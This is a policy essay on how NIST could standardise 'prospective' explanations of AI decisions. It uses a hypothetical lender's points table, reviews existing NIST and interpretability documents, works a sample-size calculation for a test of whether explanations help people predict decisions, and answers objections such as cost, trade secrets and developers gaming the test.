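Witzel and both coauthors work for PolyML, whose method their paper promotes. The method picks a few inputs, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. Witzel and colleagues claim that the finished model will then be fully interpretable, whatever algorithm it uses. This claim is too strong, because someone can know a model's inputs without knowing how it combines them. The paper also leaves out generative AI, including language models.

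The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is a memo by a policy fellow with three recommendations for the US government:

1. Fund research on how advanced AI systems work internally.
2. Sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability researchers to find and fix weaknesses in systems for high-stakes uses.
3. Prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI, for example by counting a lack of understanding as a cost.

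The third recommendation requires ranking systems by interpretability, which the memo's author admits is currently hard to define. The author suggests that NIST could start developing metrics, but calls this "potentially premature". The memo also cites *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which asked for an "AI Interpretability and Control Standards Working Group" within NIST. The group would write technical standards for giving outsiders access to a model's internal calculations while keeping the model secure. Such access would help auditors and researchers more than loan applicants.

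Shneiderman had a more direct opportunity to influence NIST. In 2024 he and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia co-chaired a series of NIST-funded workshops on ideas for more detailed guidance to supplement the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records the participants' opinions, which the National Academies don't endorse.

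In the closing session, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that AI shouldn't make consequential decisions about people unless someone can fully explain the reasoning and the people affected can contest a bad outcome. Shneiderman asked NIST's Elham Tabassi whether future guidance would cover more kinds of testing, including usability tests and trials with the public. Tabassi was interested in expanding that part of the framework. The session's record includes no recommendation to NIST about prospective explanations.

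NIST doesn't consider explainability ready for a standard. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), first published in 2024 and since changed only by minor edits, sorts possible topics into three tiers by urgency and how much science supports them. Techniques for interpretability and explainability are in the bottom tier, for topics that need "significant foundational work", because researchers haven't established how useful each technique is for each purpose. They were still in that tier in *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST presentation from March 2026.

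The top tier includes terminology, measurement methods, and documentation that developers share with users. A standard for prospective explanations would need all three, as well as explanation techniques, so some parts of it could be ready long before others.

### What the standard could require

A useful definition has to cover when an explanation is available, who can get it and what it comes from. The lender could label its points table "available to applicants before they apply; taken from the model" and a surrogate on its website "available to applicants before they apply; approximation". If the definition didn't cover availability, a readable model that the lender keeps secret would qualify. Applicants also need to know the explanation's source, because the surrogate's predictions might differ from the lender's decisions.

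The definition should also cover the whole system. Suppose the lender's model gives a first-time borrower 70 points, enough for automatic approval, but a separate program refers all first-time borrowers to staff. The points table describes the model correctly, yet the borrower would wrongly expect an automatic approval. NIST's draft documentation standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), counts only a model's structure and learned numbers as the model. It leaves out whole systems because the methods for documenting them are less mature.

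Developers would also have to keep dated records from the design stage. The lender would record why it asks its three questions, which past loans it used as data, why it set the cut-off at 60, and what it expected the 40-point bonus to achieve. If it wrote this down only after a complaint, it could adjust the reasons to fit. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend documenting a model throughout its development, and suggest making partial internal records at milestones. They expect internal documentation to be fuller than the public version, so an auditor could see more than an applicant.

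A lender that chose a black box would have to justify that choice. Rudin's weaker rule is a good starting point. It requires developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The standard could also require the comparison to use the lender's own data, include several kinds of interpretable model, and measure something that matters to the decision. If the lender reported 50 defaults per 1,000 loans with its black box and 52 with the best additive model, a regulator could judge whether avoiding two defaults per 1,000 loans justifies using a model that nobody can interpret.

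Before any test, the developer would give an independent body its explanation, the method for choosing test cases and the pass mark. Otherwise, the developer could drop awkward cases after seeing the results. The developer would also write down predictions about its system. A lender, for example, might predict that its model will correctly judge at least 90% of self-employed applicants. If the prediction fails, the lender learns that it doesn't understand its model as well as it thought.

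The lender would have to state the limits of the system's use, and should distinguish between "unsuitable" and "untested" uses. The lender might know that the model works badly for first-time borrowers but have no evidence of how well it works for people who recently moved from abroad. The system should refer both groups to staff.

Finally, each explanation would state which version of the model it describes, and the developer would repeat its tests after every update. Suppose the lender raises the cut-off from 60 to 75. The decision changes for only one of the eight kinds of applicant, those who score 70 because they have low debt and no missed payments but no steady income. Yet the rule "approve if low debt and no missed payments" is now wrong, and a steady income affects decisions for the first time.

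The lender could find this out easily by running both versions on the same applications and comparing the decisions. It might need to repeat a more laborious test with people only if enough decisions changed or the lender rewrote the explanation.

### A conformity test in numbers

A standard could also require evidence that an explanation helps people predict what the system will do. The test below illustrates this with assumed figures and doesn't come from any existing standard.

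An independent tester recruits two groups of people similar to the lender's applicants. Both groups study the same examples of past decisions, but only one gets the lender's explanation, which its members can refer to throughout the test. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on new applications. The model approves half of these, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Suppose people without the explanation get 60% right because they learn something from the examples. The tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% among people who have the explanation.

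To work out how many predictions, or *judgments*, this takes, the tester first chooses how often the test may be wrong:

- The *significance level* is 5%. If the explanation makes no difference, the test will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time.
- The *power* is 80%. If the explanation really raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the test will detect the improvement 80% of the time.

In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, which come from the bell-shaped normal curve. The number of judgments needed in each group is

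n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)²

The calculation has five steps:

1. The average of 60% and 70% is 65%. The first square root uses this average to measure how much the results would vary by chance if the explanation made no difference. It equals 0.6745, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.322.
2. The second square root measures the chance variation if the two groups really are right 60% and 70% of the time. It equals 0.671, and multiplying by 0.84 gives 0.564.
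3. The sum is 1.886 and its square is 3.557. Dividing by 0.1², or 0.01, gives about 356 judgments per group.
4. This figure assumes that every judgment is independent, as if 356 people made one each. If each person makes ten, someone who misreads the explanation may get several wrong for the same reason. The *within-person correlation* measures this overlap, with 0 meaning none. If it is 0.1, the tester must multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9.
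5. Multiplying 356 by 1.9 gives 676.4, which rounds up to 677 judgments. At ten judgments each, that takes 68 people per group, or 136 in total.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns.

| Judgments per person | Multiplier | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 356 | 356 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 499 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 677 | 68 |
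| 20 | 2.9 | 1,033 | 52 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1,745 | 44 |

However many questions each person answers, the tester will always need at least 36 people per group at this correlation.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.2, the tester would need 100 people per group instead of 68. At the original correlation, detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 65%, would take 280 people per group. A pilot study could provide a better estimate of the correlation, but someone still has to decide how large an improvement to require.

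A power of 80% is common in research but harsh for certification, because a lender whose explanation does raise accuracy to 70% would still fail one time in five. Raising the power to 90% would halve that risk and require 91 people per group.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. People might correctly predict 90% of approvals but only 50% of refusals, which averages 70%. Applicants the lender will refuse would then do no better than guessing, although they have the most to gain from a warning. The tester should report the two figures separately, and would need more people to measure each precisely.

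The choice of test cases also affects the result. If everyone judges the same ten applications, a good result may depend more on those ten than on the explanation. Giving each person a different random selection from a large pool reduces this problem.

### Objections and replies

#### It would favour one technology

Dunietz and colleagues argue that companies will widely adopt a voluntary standard only if it doesn't favour particular technologies. They also want standards to specify results and let developers choose their methods. The prediction test does this, since a points table, a what-if screen or a surrogate could pass it. But requiring a justification only from developers who choose black boxes favours readable models.

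The standard could require every developer to report the best readable model and the best black box it tried. A lender that chose a points table would have to disclose how many extra defaults it expected as a result. Reporting both models would cost more, but it would give regulators useful information about both choices.

No such change would make the "no-go" zones neutral, because deciding which uses are too important for post-hoc explanations is a political judgment. A legislature is better placed to make that judgment than NIST. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a 2020 article by the law firm Wiley on NIST's draft principles, credits the success of NIST's earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks to the agency's avoidance of such judgments.

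#### Small firms couldn't afford it

A test with 136 people might be a minor expense for a national bank but a major one for a small lender. If the lender updates its model every month, repeating the test each time would be unrealistic. *Can AI Explain Itself?* echoed Google's objection to requiring explanations everywhere, even for low-risk decisions.

The standard could limit tests with people to decisions that seriously affect someone, such as loans and benefits. Small lenders that buy the same model and use the same explanation could share one test if their applicants are similar. If a lender publishes its whole formula, a tester can check it against the lender's real decisions without recruiting anyone. That would show whether the formula is correct, but not whether applicants can use it.

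These measures wouldn't help a small lender that builds its own black box for high-stakes decisions. It would have to pay for the full test, which might push it towards a readable model or out of the market. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend adjusting documentation work to an organization's size, but applicants need accurate information from small lenders as much as from large ones.

#### It would expose trade secrets

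Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to leave proprietary information out of public documentation. This limits how much a prospective explanation can reveal. A lender that published enough for people to predict every decision would disclose everything its model does, even if it kept the formula secret.

The lender can still offer each applicant a few what-if queries about her own case. A competitor would learn very little about a large model from so few queries. But competitors could pose as many different applicants, so the lender would need to check identities.

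Bau and colleagues describe a more technical solution for auditors, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. Researchers send their analysis code to the secure computers that run the model. They can examine the model's calculations, but the owner monitors their use and limits what they download, so they can't copy its weights. An auditor with this access could check whether a lender's public summary is accurate. Applicants would still depend on the auditor, because they couldn't inspect the model themselves.

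Lenders may also fear that applicants will use an explanation to manipulate the result. How serious this is depends on the model's inputs. Applicants who respond by paying off debt become safer borrowers, but if the model rewards having a savings account, they can open one the day before applying without becoming any more likely to repay.

#### Developers would learn to pass the test

If the test cases were public, a lender could fill its leaflet with examples that closely resemble them. It could also repeat the test until the leaflet passed by chance. At the 5% significance level, a useless explanation has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in each test and an equal chance of appearing to harm. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%.

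The standard should require independent testers to choose new cases and publish every result. It also needs a separate requirement for good decisions, since a model that refuses every applicant is perfectly predictable. According to the University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI*, participants in workshops co-chaired by Shneiderman and Sloane called for independent evaluation that continues after a system is in use. A lender could do this by asking some applicants to predict their results, then comparing the predictions with its decisions.

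#### The science is too immature

Dunietz and colleagues warn that a standard written ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Witzel and colleagues, by contrast, want policy to be "aspirational" and to require more than existing methods can deliver, to push companies to invent better ones.

The warning is more convincing for requirements that depend on a particular measurement. If a standard had adopted ROAR as its test of faithfulness in 2018, developers could have improved their scores by blurring their saliency maps. But a standard can require a lender to state where its explanation comes from without endorsing any explanation method.

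*Can AI Explain Itself?* adds that how people understand explanations falls outside typical technical standard-setting. But the number of decisions people predict correctly is an ordinary measurement, which testers can report without a theory of understanding. The standard could specify how to measure it and leave the pass mark to a regulator or buyer.

NIST raises the possibility that better testing and transparency could bring much the same benefits as explanation techniques. This may well be true for a company choosing a model, but a loan applicant can't learn from average test results what will happen in her own case.

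### What could be written now

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem with two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. They sorted the requirements into those that experts can already check, those that need new AI research, and those that need help from other fields such as law. In their view, a requirement that nobody can check offers no real protection. The same sorting works for a prospective standard.

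| Requirement | Could be written now | Needs research first |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Labels for when an explanation is available, to whom, and what it comes from | How to classify an explanation that a language model writes about itself |
| Design-time evidence | Dated records of data, choices and expected behaviour | Which records help people foresee a system's behaviour |
| Justification for a black box | A comparison with several interpretable models on tables of meaningful facts | How to measure interpretability, and what to compare with for images and text |
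| Predictions before testing | Advance registration of the explanation, test method and pass mark | What the pass mark should be, and whether results carry over to real use |
| Declared limits | A list of tested, untested and unsuitable uses | How to detect an important condition that nobody listed |
| Tests after updates | Version labels and a count of changed decisions | How much a model can change before its explanation needs a new test with people |

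The second column consists mostly of records and labels, which an auditor can check without settling any scientific dispute. Canada already requires something similar. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as Shen and colleagues quote it, government departments must publish a plain-language description of how a system's components work. Applicants can read this in advance, but it may not be detailed enough for them to predict a decision.

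Some of the research could begin now. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) lists how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards as one of NIST's open questions. A lender could help answer this for loans by comparing its applicants' predictions with its later decisions.

The research on limits is harder because, as Shen and colleagues point out, software can easily flag a change in the data a system receives but can't reliably tell which changes matter. In a lender's data, applicants' incomes might rise with inflation, which may do no harm, or a new kind of loan might make existing debts look smaller than they are. A lender that investigated every change would waste most of its effort, but if it ignored small changes, it might miss the understated debts.

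The conformity test is more basically difficult to apply to language models, because it is designed for outputs that are either approvals or refusals. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, and changing one word can reverse the advice. Researchers would have to decide which aspects of an answer people need to predict, such as whether the model will refuse a request or recommend a particular treatment, and find a consistent way to score them.

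A standard can include finished and unfinished parts. In the ISO/IEC style that NIST's draft follows, "shall" marks what a developer must do to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. The committee could use "shall" for the labels, dated records and registration of tests, and "should" for the test with people. It could change the test with people to a "shall" in a later edition if the research justified it.

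The committee might not need to start a new document. Amironesei and Dunietz designed their documentation templates to accept add-ons called *profiles*, so someone could write a profile for prospective explanations. The test with people would fit better under NIST's other draft standard, the general framework for designing AI tests. NIST guaranteed to consider comments on the documentation draft only if they arrived by September 16, 2026. But it plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI, and members could propose additions there.

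Researchers would then have to find out whether the standard helped. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, recommends measuring results before and after a standard takes effect and comparing the affected group with a similar unaffected one. If lenders adopted the standard at different times, researchers could compare how often applicants at early and late adopters correctly predicted the lenders' decisions. Lane notes that randomized trials can be very expensive but that studies using existing data can be much cheaper. Lenders already keep records of applications and refusals, so the main extra expense would be asking applicants what they expected.
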